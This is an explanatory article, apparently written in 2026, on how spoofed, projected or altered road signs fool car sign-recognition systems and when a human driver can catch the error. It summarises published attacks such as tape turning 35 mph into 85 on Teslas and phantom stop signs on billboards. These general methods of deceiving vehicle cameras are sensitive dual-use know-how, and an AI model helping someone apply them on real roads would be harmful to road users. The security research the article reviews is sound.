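# Spoofed road signs from driver warnings to driverless cars: which safety assumptions fail when no human checks the sign

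## How a car reads a road sign and what it does with the result

Traffic sign recognition software finds road signs in a car's camera images and reads their type and value. It is common equipment. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, searched the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 had windscreen cameras for this purpose. Many cars show the result as a small symbol on the dashboard, which the driver may heed or ignore, while others use it to change the car's speed.

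A spoofed sign is a forged, altered or projected sign meant to make a vehicle detect a rule that does not apply, such as a 90 km/h limit on a town street. The effect of a successful spoof depends on what the car does with the reading and whether anyone is watching the road.

### From the camera to the display or the brakes

A car approaches an ordinary 50 km/h sign beside a town road while a camera behind its windscreen films the scene at, say, 30 pictures a second. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second, so a sign that becomes legible at 50 metres stays in view for about three and a half seconds, or roughly 100 pictures.

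Each picture goes to a detector, a neural network that locates objects of known types. Wang and colleagues distinguish one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which are fast, from two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which are more accurate. The detector outputs a box around the sign, a label and a confidence score. In some designs, a separate classifier then uses the contents of the box to determine whether the limit is 50, 60 or 80. In either case, the label comes from a fixed list, and this step does not test whether the limit makes sense on that road.

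Glare or a passing lorry can make a single picture misleading, so tracking software links the boxes from one picture to the next and counts several agreeing readings as one sign. Wang and colleagues put the usual memory of such tracking at under three seconds, though many commercial systems also keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it.

Some cars then compare the reading with a map. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe high-definition maps that record lanes, signs and obstacles. Companies build these maps with lidar (laser ranging) and other sensors, and reports from other vehicles can keep them current. Designers must decide in advance whether the car follows the camera or the map when they disagree, and neither choice is always right. At new roadworks, for example, the camera has the correct limit while the map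 still has the old one. Radar and lidar are of little help because they mainly detect distance and shape, which reveal little about a printed digit. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), a paper on infrared attacks, notes that cameras are often the only source of information for detecting signs.

Up to this point, a car that only informs its driver and a car that drives itself can run the same software, but they use the resulting value differently. An advisory system shows it as a symbol on a display, perhaps with a chime. The Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on unit that researchers have spoofed repeatedly, consists of a windscreen camera and a small screen, and it leaves control of the car's speed to the driver.

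On the controlling path, the value goes to the planner, the software that chooses the car's course and speed. A limit of 50 caps the target speed, and the controller applies throttle or brakes to close the gap between the target and actual speed. For a stop sign, the planner sets a point on the road where the speed must reach zero. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) lists possible goals for an attacker, namely sudden braking from a false stop sign, fast driving from a false speed limit, and a detour from a false no-entry sign. These are part of a threat model, not test results, but they follow directly from how the controlling path works.

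Not every car has these separate steps. Deng and colleagues also describe end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images into a steering angle and a speed. It need not produce an explicit reading of the sign, so an engineer may have nothing to compare with the map.

### Who watches and who responds

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International and commonly known as J3016, provides the usual vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine share the driving. It defines six levels by who steers, who controls the speed, who watches for events and reacts to them, and who performs the fallback, which means taking over the driving or ending the trip safely when the system cannot continue. Its examples of events that call for a reaction include traffic signs. The left-hand column below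 groups the levels by what they demand of a person, using names that are not SAE's.

| Group | SAE level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory assistance | 0, No Driving Automation | Informs or warns | Driver | Driver |
| Supervised control | 1, Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, within limits | Driver | Driver, immediately |
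| Supervised control | 2, Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed, within limits | Driver | Driver, immediately |
| Unsupervised control | 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | System | System; a person takes over on request or after an evident failure |
| Unsupervised control | 4, High Driving Automation | Does all the driving under set conditions, including the fallback | System | System |
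| Unsupervised control | 5, Full Driving Automation | Does all the driving wherever a typical driver could, including the fallback | System | System |

J3016 excludes advisory systems, which only inform or warn the driver, from its taxonomy because they take over no part of the driving. However, a consumer chart from SAE International (2021) places warnings at Level 0, along with momentary assistance. Automatic emergency braking is therefore a Level 0 function even though it applies the brakes, so a Level 0 car may still act on a false detection.

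The level applies to the feature in use. One car can offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, and the driver's duties change when one replaces the other. The level also does not depend on how well people do their part. Under J3016, a driver who looks at a phone while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

The most important distinction for spoofed signs is between Level 2 and Level 3 automation. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road and correct the car when it reacts wrongly. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat does not have to watch the road and only has to respond to a request to intervene or an obvious failure, such as a broken suspension part. A forged sign that the software reads with high confidence may cause neither, because no component has failed and nothing prompts the system to issue a request.

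Papers on attacks use the levels loosely. Nassi and colleagues write in *bAdvertisement* that a Level 0 or Level 1 system could issue a false notification, and they attribute dangerous manoeuvres only to Level 2 and above. But under J3016, a Level 1 feature may already control the speed. Deng and colleagues count five levels, from 0 to 4, and put Tesla's efforts at Level 3. A result reported "at Level 3" may therefore come from a car whose driver was supposed to be watching the whole time, so it is safer to judge a result by what the car did and what its driver had to do.

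SAE has since revised the document. A reseller's listing of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) gives new short descriptions of the levels, with the warning that these are not the definitions. The descriptions keep the same boundary between Levels 2 and 3. At Levels 1 and 2 the driver must continually supervise the system, and at Level 3 a human must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction.

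### Kinds of spoof

An appearing attack makes the system detect a sign that is not there, while a hiding attack makes it miss a real one. Wang and colleagues associate appearing attacks with printed posters that pass for whole signs, and hiding attacks with stickers on genuine signs. Altering a digit on a speed limit sign is partly like both, because the system misses the true limit and reads a false one instead.

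A phantom is a projected or displayed image without depth that a car treats as a real object or sign. It is one way to carry out an appearing attack. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi and colleagues also use the word for flat printed images, which they hid in an advertisement so that human readers would not notice them.

Some spoofs affect a camera without being noticeable to a person. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* presents an infrared display that a camera detects but a person cannot see. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, survey others: flickering light that looks normal to the eye but puts stripes in the camera image, and reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day but show up at night in the car's own headlights. In one experiment in their survey, sunlight reflected from a round mirror made the classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80.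 During an invisible attack, a driver still sees the true sign and can follow it if they control the speed, but an empty car has no one to read it.

An attack's success in the laboratory does not reliably predict its success on the road. Wang and colleagues tested published hiding attacks on four car models on sale, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. However, some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, and a driver cannot tell which cars are affected.

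Spoofing differs from breaking into the car's software. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) contrasts its projected signs with well-known attacks that compromised a car's firmware. The projector needs no access to the vehicle, and the car's software runs exactly as its makers wrote it, so securing the car's computers is no defence. Two other attacks are harder to classify. Deng and colleagues describe attackers who feed false reports into a shared map, which is an attack on data and networks but would damage the source that might expose a spoofed sign. *bAdvertisement* describes an attacker who breaks into a printing house's computer rather than the car's.

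A car can misread a sign without any attacker. Dirt may cover a digit, or the camera may pick up an exit-lane sign from the main carriageway. Nassi and colleagues mention in *bAdvertisement* that a Tesla mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt, and that another mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Inside the software, these errors look much the same as a spoof. But accidental errors happen at random, and engineers can estimate how often, whereas an attacker can choose the junction, hour and sign that will do the most harm, and can repeat what worked.

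### Five cases

Five cases bring out how far a human check would help.

The first is a stop sign that flashes up for a fraction of a second. Nassi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers put one into a McDonald's advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarising an article in Wired, says a flash of 0.42 seconds was enough to fool the Tesla and 0.125 seconds was enough for a Mobileye unit. At 30 frames a second, those flashes last about thirteen and four frames. The test is more than five years old, so it doesn't show how the software Tesla ships in 2026 would respond. A human driver would probably miss the flash, and one who noticed it would assume it was part of the billboard.

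The next case is a digit altered with tape so that a low limit reads as a high one. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of attacks on the perception of automated vehicles, lists modified signs among the things that can make a car misread a speed limit. Whether a person would believe the altered sign depends on the workmanship and on the road. Crude tape is easy to spot, and a motorway limit outside a school looks absurd however neat the lettering, but a change from 50 to 60 might fool anyone.

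A convincing forged sign on a pole would fool most people, because it has the right size, colour and height and stands where signs usually stand. The driver's eyes are therefore a weak safeguard against it, even in a car with no automation. Local knowledge can at most make the driver doubt the sign. Nassi and colleagues conceded in *MobilBye* that depth sensors, which can expose a flat projection, do not help against a solid sign that an attacker has made and put up.

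A stop sign can also appear in an advertisement, such as a photograph on a poster or the side of a bus. It stays there for weeks, and whoever put it there may have meant no harm. People see the sign and drive on because they know it is part of an advertisement, but a detector that relies on shape alone doesn't use that context.

In the last case, somebody holds up a placard with a written command, such as to turn left or drive on. Conventional traffic sign recognition would return nothing, because its list of signs does not include sentences. The placard matters for cars that use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and can answer, reason or choose actions in words. Most human drivers would read the placard and ignore it, unless the person holding it wore a uniform or a road worker's jacket.

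### What is on the road in late 2026

Most automation in private cars is supervised. Global Times, in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, cites a July 2026 figure from China's industry ministry of 70.5 percent penetration for Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), carmakers are now adding "Level 2+" to more cars, a trade name for advanced Level 2 systems, many of which allow hands-free driving. J3016 has no such level, and the driver of a Level 2+ car is still responsible for watching the road, both in the United States and under the United Nations rules.

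Some carmakers have meanwhile pulled back from offering Level 3 in private cars in Europe. S&P Global reported in April 2026 that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz would probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Stellantis had shelved its own programme in 2025. High cost, weak demand, slow regulation and narrow operating conditions counted against these systems, and the manufacturer is liable while they drive.

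Driverless taxis already operate without a human driver to check road signs. In *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a Russian reference page on the SAE levels, Kommersant credits Waymo with the first Level 4 taxi service, in 2020, and reports that no system had reached Level 5 by the start of 2026. In August 2026, AVSC (2026), an industry consortium linked to SAE, described automated vehicle deployments as still expanding and published guidance on training remote assistants, who advise driverless cars from a distance but do not steer them.

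China will make a safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems compulsory from July 2027. According to Global Times, such a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver. That driver would pass the stop sign in the advertisement without slowing, but would very likely obey the forged one on the pole.

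## Why a false warning usually does little harm

A driver-assistance unit that shows 90 km/h on a street with a limit of 30 has made a gross error, but the car still travels at whatever speed the driver chooses. The message can hurt someone only if the driver believes it and acts on it. The argument that advisory assistance is safe despite such errors has five premises:

1. The driver sees the road independently of the camera.
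2. The driver notices when the message conflicts with the road.
3. The driver has time to notice before the car is in danger.
4. The driver keeps control of the speed and the steering.
5. The driver loses little by ignoring a wrong message.

If all five assumptions hold, a spoof that deceives the camera only puts a wrong symbol on a screen. The assumption about control is the safest, because a device that just informs the driver cannot operate the pedals. The driver usually has time to notice the error, too. An ordinary car needs several seconds of firm acceleration to get from 30 to 90 km/h, and on a town street the driver will see plenty of reasons to doubt the display in that time.

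The driver and the camera look at the same street through the same windscreen, so the driver is an independent check on the camera only when different things deceive them. A sign projected onto a hedge may deceive the camera alone, but a well-made forgery on a pole can deceive both. The driver will also find it harder to notice a false speed limit that is close to the true one.

### What the Mobileye 630 PRO accepted

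Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel tested how easily a false sign can deceive the camera of an advisory device. They fitted a Mobileye 630 PRO to a Renault Captur and drove the car in a straight line, at about 25 km/h, towards a white screen that showed a projected road sign. *MobilBye* first described the experiments in 2019, and a revised account, *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, appeared at a vehicle security workshop in February 2021.

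The device read the projections as real signs from average distances of roughly 5 to 16 metres, depending on the projection's size, and did not recognise any smaller than 16 centimetres across. At 25 km/h, a car covers 16 metres in a little over two seconds. A projection lasting 100 milliseconds was enough, during which the car moved about 70 centimetres. Shorter flashes failed, which the researchers thought was probably because of the camera's frame rate. They also made 20 drives for each hour of the day. The spoof could succeed at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night.

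The device accepted every wrongly coloured sign, including a speed limit in black and white. But it rejected the speed limit on all seven of the wrong shapes the researchers tried: a triangle, a rectangle, a pentagon, a hexagon, a star, an arrow and a random polygon.

They then projected 21 numbers, most of which appear on no real speed limit sign. The display showed nothing for 15 of these. It showed 5 as 5, rounded 69, 71 and 88 down to 60, 70 and 80, and turned both 180 and 190 into 110. Nassi and colleagues concluded that the system does not ignore incorrect limits and assigns them to similar real signs, but this fits at most six of the numbers. The device in effect ignored the other 15, although the experiment cannot show whether it had a rule against impossible limits or failed to match the digits.

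In the best-known trial, on an urban road with a limit of 30 km/h, a drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building as the Captur drove by. The Mobileye display changed to 90, but the car did not speed up. The 2019 version of the paper nevertheless refers to "effectively remote controlling a targeted car". The 2021 version drops that phrase and says that the projections cause false warnings, which is all the experiment supports.

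In 2020 Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested the same device, the Mobileye 630, in *Phantom of the ADAS*. They embedded a road sign in an advertisement on a digital screen, and the device again issued a false notification. The same set of billboard experiments also stopped a Tesla. According to the Wired article *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, the "billboard" was a television-sized screen beside a small road.

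For *bAdvertisement*, in 2022, Nassi and colleagues projected signs onto the leaves of a tree, and the Mobileye device accepted those too. They also printed a lottery advertisement with the winning numbers in circles and fixed it to the back of a car. They had changed one number from 35 to 30 because the device recognised 30 km/h signs but not 35. In a closed car park, the device in the following car reported a limit of 30. It also reported a limit of 50, a number from the original advertisement. The second result is closer to a simple misreading than to an attack, and it suggests that an ordinary poster could produce the same message.

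Senior Mobileye executives told a reporter for Ars Technica's *Signs from above* that the drone demonstration involved no exploit, vulnerability or flaw. They reserved the word "spoofing" for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as an attack. The reporter replied that the camera had accepted a street sign that no human driver would accept, but he also granted that a Level 0 device had very little potential to do real harm. When a device only advises the driver, a cruder fake reflects worse on the camera but is also less likely to mislead the driver.

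That reasoning does not cover a 100-millisecond flash, which many drivers would not see. They would find a new number on the display with no roadside sign to explain it. The same thing happens when the device correctly reads a sign the driver missed, which is much of its purpose. A driver therefore cannot sensibly reject every message that lacks a visible cause, and has to judge whether the number suits the road. Drivers would immediately recognize 90 as wrong for a narrow university street, but they might well accept a false 50 in a 30 zone.

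All these tests date from 2019 to 2022 and concern one add-on unit, so they do not show what the cameras in new cars would accept. The attacks that Wang and colleagues later tried on four production cars mostly failed, but they were meant to hide real signs rather than create false ones.

### The path to harm as a product

Several things must go wrong in succession before a false message injures another road user, and their probabilities multiply:

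P(harm) = a × f × u × r

- a is the probability that the system accepts the spoofed sign.
- f is the probability that the driver follows the message, once the system has accepted the sign.
- u is the probability that nobody corrects the mistake in time, once the driver has followed it.
- r is the probability that another road user is in the way, once the mistake has gone uncorrected.

The Ben-Gurion experiments bear on a alone. They recorded the display and did not measure how drivers responded to it.

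An example with invented numbers illustrates the rest of the chain. Cars with an advisory device pass a projected 90 km/h sign in a 30 km/h zone a million times, with a = 0.8, f = 0.01, u = 0.05 and r = 0.01. The device shows the false limit on 800,000 passes. On 8,000 of those the driver starts to speed up, and on 400 of these nobody corrects the mistake in time. In four of those 400, another road user is in the way, so the probability of harm is 0.000004 per pass.

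Even if the device accepted the spoofed sign every time, the four cases would only become five. The human factors, f and u, together reduce the total by a factor of 2,000, regardless of how good the camera is. A mediocre camera can therefore be good enough for an advisory system, and the acceptance rate in an experiment is by itself a poor measure of danger.

However, the factors are not independent. A driver who accelerates towards 90 on a narrow street is probably tired, distracted or new to the area, which also makes the driver less likely to recover in time. An estimate of u from all drivers should therefore not be applied to the few who have already followed the message. If half of these drivers failed to correct themselves, instead of one in twenty, the four cases in the example would become 40.

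The formula also covers messages that show too low a speed. If the display shows 30 on a motorway, a driver who follows it brakes, and the road user in the way is the driver behind. The formula leaves out crashes that involve only the driver's own car, which would need a separate last factor for the bend or the wall.

### Speed assistance in every new European car

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires this kind of advice in new motor vehicles. Their intelligent speed assistance must compare the vehicle's speed with the limit and tell the driver when the vehicle is over it, either through the accelerator or through other dedicated and effective feedback. A note by the Council of the European Union (2021) gives the start dates as 6 July 2022 for new types of vehicle and 7 July 2024 for all new vehicles, including lorries and buses.

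The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the test procedures and approval requirements for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Its annex, in a text from the Council of the European Union, says that makers must design the system to avoid or minimise errors under real driving conditions. The law thus allows for some errors, and it leaves the driver able to deal with them. *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, a notice from the European Transport Safety Council, says that every type of system must let the driver override it and switch it off for the rest of the journey. The European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* likewise describes the driver as always in control, and says that makers can choose among four forms of feedback.

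Some of these forms do more than advise the driver. ETSC favours systems that cut engine power when the car reaches the limit, until the driver pushes the accelerator further down. A car with such a system acts on a misread sign, at least mildly. The driver can still override it but has to act to do so, whereas a driver who gets only a chime or a symbol can ignore it.

If the system reads a speed limit that is too low, it warns or slows a driver who isn't speeding, and if it reads one that is too high, it fails to warn a driver who is. Neither error pushes anyone to go faster, because the system is designed to slow speeding drivers down. A spoofed 90 sign in a 30 zone would deprive a driver of a warning, but it would do active harm only if the driver took the displayed number as permission to go that fast.

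Speed limit systems already make many mistakes with genuine signs. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, tested three cars on real roads. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that the worst performer, an MG ZS, showed the correct limit over 91.3 percent of the distance, just above the EU's threshold for approval. But at the points where the limit changed, it was right only 74.3 percent of the time, even allowing for delays of up to two seconds. The best car, a BMW i5, scored 98.39 percent by distance and 90.3 percent by change, according to Auto Express.

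The two scores differ because cars spend most of a journey between changes. For example, on a hypothetical 20-kilometre route with ten speed limit changes, a system that misses three, and shows the wrong limit for 500 metres after each, is right over 92.5 percent of the distance but at only 70 percent of the changes. The score by change is more useful for studying spoofing because it measures how often the dashboard is wrong when a driver reaches a new sign. According to Thatcham, the three systems make up 10 percent of those in new cars, so the results cannot give an average for the whole market.

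Some of the causes resemble the experiments. The third car, a Tesla Model Y, had trouble with LED speed limit signs and on rural roads where its map data were poorer. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page from an owner's manual, lists dirty signs, signs between a main road and its exit, illuminated signs, and signs attached to another vehicle. The last resembles the lottery advertisement on the back of a car. By listing these cases in the manual, Kia leaves the driver to spot them on the road.

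Thatcham's scores count wrong displays, not crashes or near misses. They show that cars in everyday use routinely display false speed information, but not that this is harmless.

### Distrust and overreliance

After repeated errors, drivers will most likely start ignoring the messages. Thatcham told Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, that 74.3 percent was too low for most drivers to accept and trust the system. In Auto Express, a tester named Al-Ani gave the errors as a reason people turn it off. He did not say how many drivers do so, but his explanation is plausible for a system that comes back on every time the car starts.

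A driver who has stopped paying attention to warnings is well protected against a spoofed speed limit, because f is close to zero, but also ignores true warnings. Ignoring one false message does almost no harm, as the advisory argument assumes, but a habit of ignoring messages removes the benefit for which the EU made the system compulsory. That habit does more harm when true warnings are better at saving lives.

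Drivers seem willing to listen at first. *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), a draft test procedure from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, cites a 2025 survey in which more than 60 percent of American drivers said they would accept sound and visual warnings when they exceeded the speed limit. About half said they would accept a system that slowed the car. These drivers were responding to the idea of such a system, so their answers do not show what they would do after a month of wrong readings.

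Overreliance has the opposite effect. A driver whose display has been right for weeks has little reason to look for the sign, and may come to treat the display as the limit itself. A more accurate system shows the driver fewer errors, but the driver is more likely to follow each one. With invented figures, a system that is wrong at one change in four and has an f of 1 percent misleads its driver at 2.5 changes in a thousand. A system that is wrong at only one change in ten, but has an f of 3 percent, misleads its driver at 3 in a thousand. Neither Thatcham's scores nor the Mobileye tests can show whether drivers' trust really grows that fast.

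Deliberate spoofing makes this trade-off worse. An attacker only needs the system to be wrong at the chosen place. If engineers reduce ordinary misreadings without making the camera harder to spoof, a stays the same for the attacker while f goes up. The advisory system's safety then depends more on drivers checking a display they have less and less reason to check.

### When the sign deceives the driver too

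The strongest objection to the advisory argument is a convincing forged sign on a pole, which deceives people as well as cameras. The driver sees nothing that conflicts with the warning, so f and u may both be high, and the driver's full control of the car makes no difference.

The display can also make a forged sign more convincing. A driver who is unsure about a 70 km/h sign may see 70 on the dashboard too and take this as confirmation. But the device got its number from the same sign, so the match adds no evidence unless the system has also checked another source, such as a map.

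The objection is sound, but it narrows the argument rather than defeating it. Most of the harm comes from the sign itself, and the warning only makes the driver more confident in it. The objection does rule out the broader claim that a human driver will catch whatever the camera gets wrong. Drivers catch errors that look wrong to a person, such as a sign on a tree or a lottery number on a bus, but miss many that look plausible.

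A missing sign poses a similar difficulty and can be fatal. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-old men drove into an intersection in Hillsborough County, Florida, without stopping, and a lorry with the right of way hit their car and killed them. Police said the stop sign was lying at the side of the road. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of US wrongful convictions, three young people who had stolen other road signs in the area were convicted of manslaughter by a jury in 1997 and sentenced to 15 years each.

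Nobody has established who or what brought the sign down, although the case is often told as one of fatal vandalism. The defendants admitted the other thefts but denied touching this sign. One witness at the trial had seen a lorry backing towards it the day before the crash, and found it on the ground when he returned from lunch. CBS News' *A Question Of Roadside Justice* reported that other witnesses swore it had been down for days. In March 2001 an appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions because of improper remarks in the prosecution's closing argument, and the state attorney's office dismissed the charges that May.

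The case is still relevant to the advisory argument because the driver had his eyes, full control of his car and no dashboard display to mislead him. On a dark rural road, the sign was his main cue to stop, and nothing alerted him that it was missing. The causal link is open to some dispute. In the Los Angeles Times article *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997), an official of the public defender's office points out that other people had driven through the intersection and survived, and questions whether the fallen sign caused the deaths. In terms of the formula, their survival may only mean that no lorry was coming when they crossed.

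At least 11 people testified that they had noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash, but none had reported it, so what they saw did not help anyone else. Such damage was not unusual. A county engineer told the Los Angeles Times that vandals, thieves and collisions had damaged or removed a quarter of the road signs ever put up in the Tampa area.

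## When the car acts and a driver is supposed to correct it

A driver can safely ignore a wrong speed limit on the dashboard, because the car does not act on it. Under supervised control, if the cruise control takes its speed from road signs, the car acts on a wrong reading unless the driver intervenes. To intervene, the driver has to notice what the car is doing, judge that it is wrong and undo it.

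This replaces one factor in the product that gives the probability of harm. For an advisory device, f was the probability that the driver follows a false message. With supervised control, c takes its place, the probability that the car acts on a sign it has accepted:

P(harm) = a × c × u × r

The other three factors keep their meanings. In the invented example of a million passes, an advisory device with an f of 0.01 led to four cases of harm. If a car acts on every sign it accepts, c is 1 and the four cases become 400, with the camera and the chance of correction unchanged.

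In practice, the chance of correction will change, and it could rise or fall. In the advisory case, u applied only to drivers who had already believed an absurd number, and they were unlikely to catch their own mistake. When the car acts by itself, u also applies to attentive drivers, most of whom would probably stop a gross error.

But these drivers have to catch an action they did not start. Adaptive cruise control routinely slows down and speeds up for good reasons, so a driver who feels the car brake must work out whether the car has detected something the driver missed. Overriding the brakes is a bad mistake if there really is a child in the road, so a sensible driver may well hesitate.

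### The 35 mph sign that a Tesla read as 85

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the security company's 18 months of work on altered signs. The researchers began with a webcam and their own sign classifier. When they put stickers on the signs, the classifier identified a stop sign as an "added lane" sign and a 35 mph sign as a 45 mph sign. They then stopped testing stop signs, because cars of the time did not brake for them, and tried the altered speed limit signs on two Teslas built in 2016, a Model S and a Model X. Both had Tesla's Hardware Pack 1, whose camera system used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip.

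With the stickers on the sign, the car displayed a limit of 85 mph. The team removed stickers until only a short strip of black tape on the digit 3 remained, and the display still showed 85. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. Mobileye replied that such a change can also fool human drivers, according to *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020).

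However, a driver who overlooks the tape but still reads 35 knows the right limit and can correct the car. The check fails only if the driver also reads 85 and believes it on a 35 mph road.

The false limit affected the car's speed through Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC). When the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever, TACC set its target speed to the limit the camera had detected, and the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The researcher at the wheel braked well before it reached that speed, at about 50 mph according to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit*. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph in testing, which would mean they reached 85 mph. McAfee's own account of its demonstration supports only the claims that TACC took the false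 limit as its target and that the car began to accelerate.

The camera misread the sign much less consistently than the cruise control acted on the misreading. Over four days the researchers made 125 runs in a Model X with various arrangements of stickers. In the 43 runs with the single strip, the camera read 85 in 25, or 58 percent. If the runs were independent, a true rate anywhere between about 43 and 72 percent would fit that result. But once the camera had misread the sign, a McAfee spokesperson told The Register, TACC set the wrong target speed every time. Nothing between the camera and the cruise control rejected a limit of 85 mph. In the formula, a was about 0.58 and c was 1.

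The figure of 100 percent applies only if the driver double-taps the lever after the misreading, and McAfee thought that the attack worked only with the first version of TACC. The driver of these Teslas therefore still had to request the speed limit before the car adopted 85, and a glance at the display beforehand could have warned them. A system that adopts each new limit automatically gives the driver no chance to check it first.

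In what it called very limited testing, McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not misread the sign. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras by then, and its newest cars did not appear to read speed limit signs. The result therefore applies to one generation of hardware. Cars with that hardware stayed on the road, and neither Tesla nor Mobileye had told McAfee of any plan to change them.

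Both McAfee and Mobileye cited the driver when they played down the danger. McAfee told The Register that the driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake, and that collision avoidance might also help. Mobileye said the system was meant to assist a human driver, not to support autonomous driving. Steve Povolny of McAfee told Beene that an attack in the wild was quite improbable "until we have truly autonomous vehicles". These are judgements about u, which the test could not measure because the researcher in the driver's seat knew what was about to happen.

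### Braking for things that were not there

Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University had only changed the display of a Mobileye 630 with their projected signs, but they also tested a car that could brake. They used a Tesla Model X with two versions of Tesla's later hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3. In one test, they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the HW 2.5 car towards the image with cruise control set at 18 mph. The dashboard showed a person ahead, and the car braked to 14 mph.

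The car slowed by 4 mph after the phantom appeared, without any command from the driver, whereas the driver in McAfee's test had to operate a lever. The slowdown was mild, and people sometimes overstate what the test showed.

The researchers then measured how long a phantom stop sign has to last for the car to detect it. They put a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla and projected stop signs for one to 24 frames, at 24 frames a second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. They showed longer flashes fewer times, from 24 times for a single frame to 15 for ten frames and once for a full second. The pattern is clear, but the detection rate at each duration rests on few trials. With the screen two metres away, the experiment also didn't test detection from a normal driving distance.

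In *Demo*, a short paper from a February 2021 workshop, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues describe how a Tesla with HW 3 stopped for a stop sign that they had inserted into a McDonald's advertisement for 500 milliseconds. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television on a campus road while the car was running Autopilot, Tesla's combination of cruise control and automatic steering.

The team's web page gives the duration as 125 milliseconds, but the paper's figure of 500 milliseconds fits the measurements on the white screen much better. Wired reported 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye device, so the page may give that device's figure by mistake.

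The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither could have detected a solid object where the pedestrian was projected. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car relies on the camera when the sensors conflict. This was a guess about the design, but such a policy would be reasonable, because braking for a phantom pedestrian is usually a smaller mistake than driving into a real one.

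Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, after those tests, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Cars without radar have no radar reading to contradict the camera, but their image software is also years newer than the software tested. The old tests therefore cannot show whether a current Tesla is easier or harder to deceive.

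All these demonstrations took place on closed roads. They show that a phantom could make a production car brake, but not how likely it would be to do so in traffic, because the advertisement test produced no success rate and the pedestrian test took place at 18 mph. The people in the car were expecting the phantom, and no other traffic was at risk. The experiments therefore give evidence for a and c, but almost none for u and r.

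### Tests from 2025 and 2026

When McAfee chose to study speed limits rather than stop signs, cars did not yet brake for stop signs. A Tesla feature now detects traffic lights and stop signs and controls how the car stops and moves off. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) describes field experiments in which researchers recorded the car's movements at several speed limits and fitted a mathematical model of driving to each kind of behaviour. The car responded strongly to the gap between its actual and desired speeds when stopping, and it accelerated more conservatively.

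The signs and lights in the study were genuine, so it is not evidence of a spoof. It does show that automatic braking for a stop sign, which a phantom would exploit, is now an ordinary product feature. It also suggests that a false instruction to stop would have a stronger effect than a false instruction to speed up.

Recent spoofing experiments have mostly tested recognition. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tried artificially generated signs on the commercial recognition systems of two leading car brands. The researchers drove each vehicle past a sign ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the sign either straight ahead or to the side. In 97 percent of runs, the car displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning.

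This value of a is high for production cars, whereas Wang and colleagues had poor results with hiding attacks. But the experiment counted an attack as successful if a symbol appeared on the dashboard or central screen. A cruise control that adopted a limit of 5 km/h on an open road would brake hard, and the experiment does not show whether either car would have done so.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* simulated its infrared display digitally and ran the images through sign classifiers, some of which mistook a German 30 km/h sign for a different limit, such as 80. The paper notes that confusing one limit with another could be especially dangerous, but neither this study nor the 2025 team's showed a supervised car changing its speed. The public evidence that a spoofed sign can cause this still comes largely from the 2016 Teslas and the Model X.

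### How long a driver has

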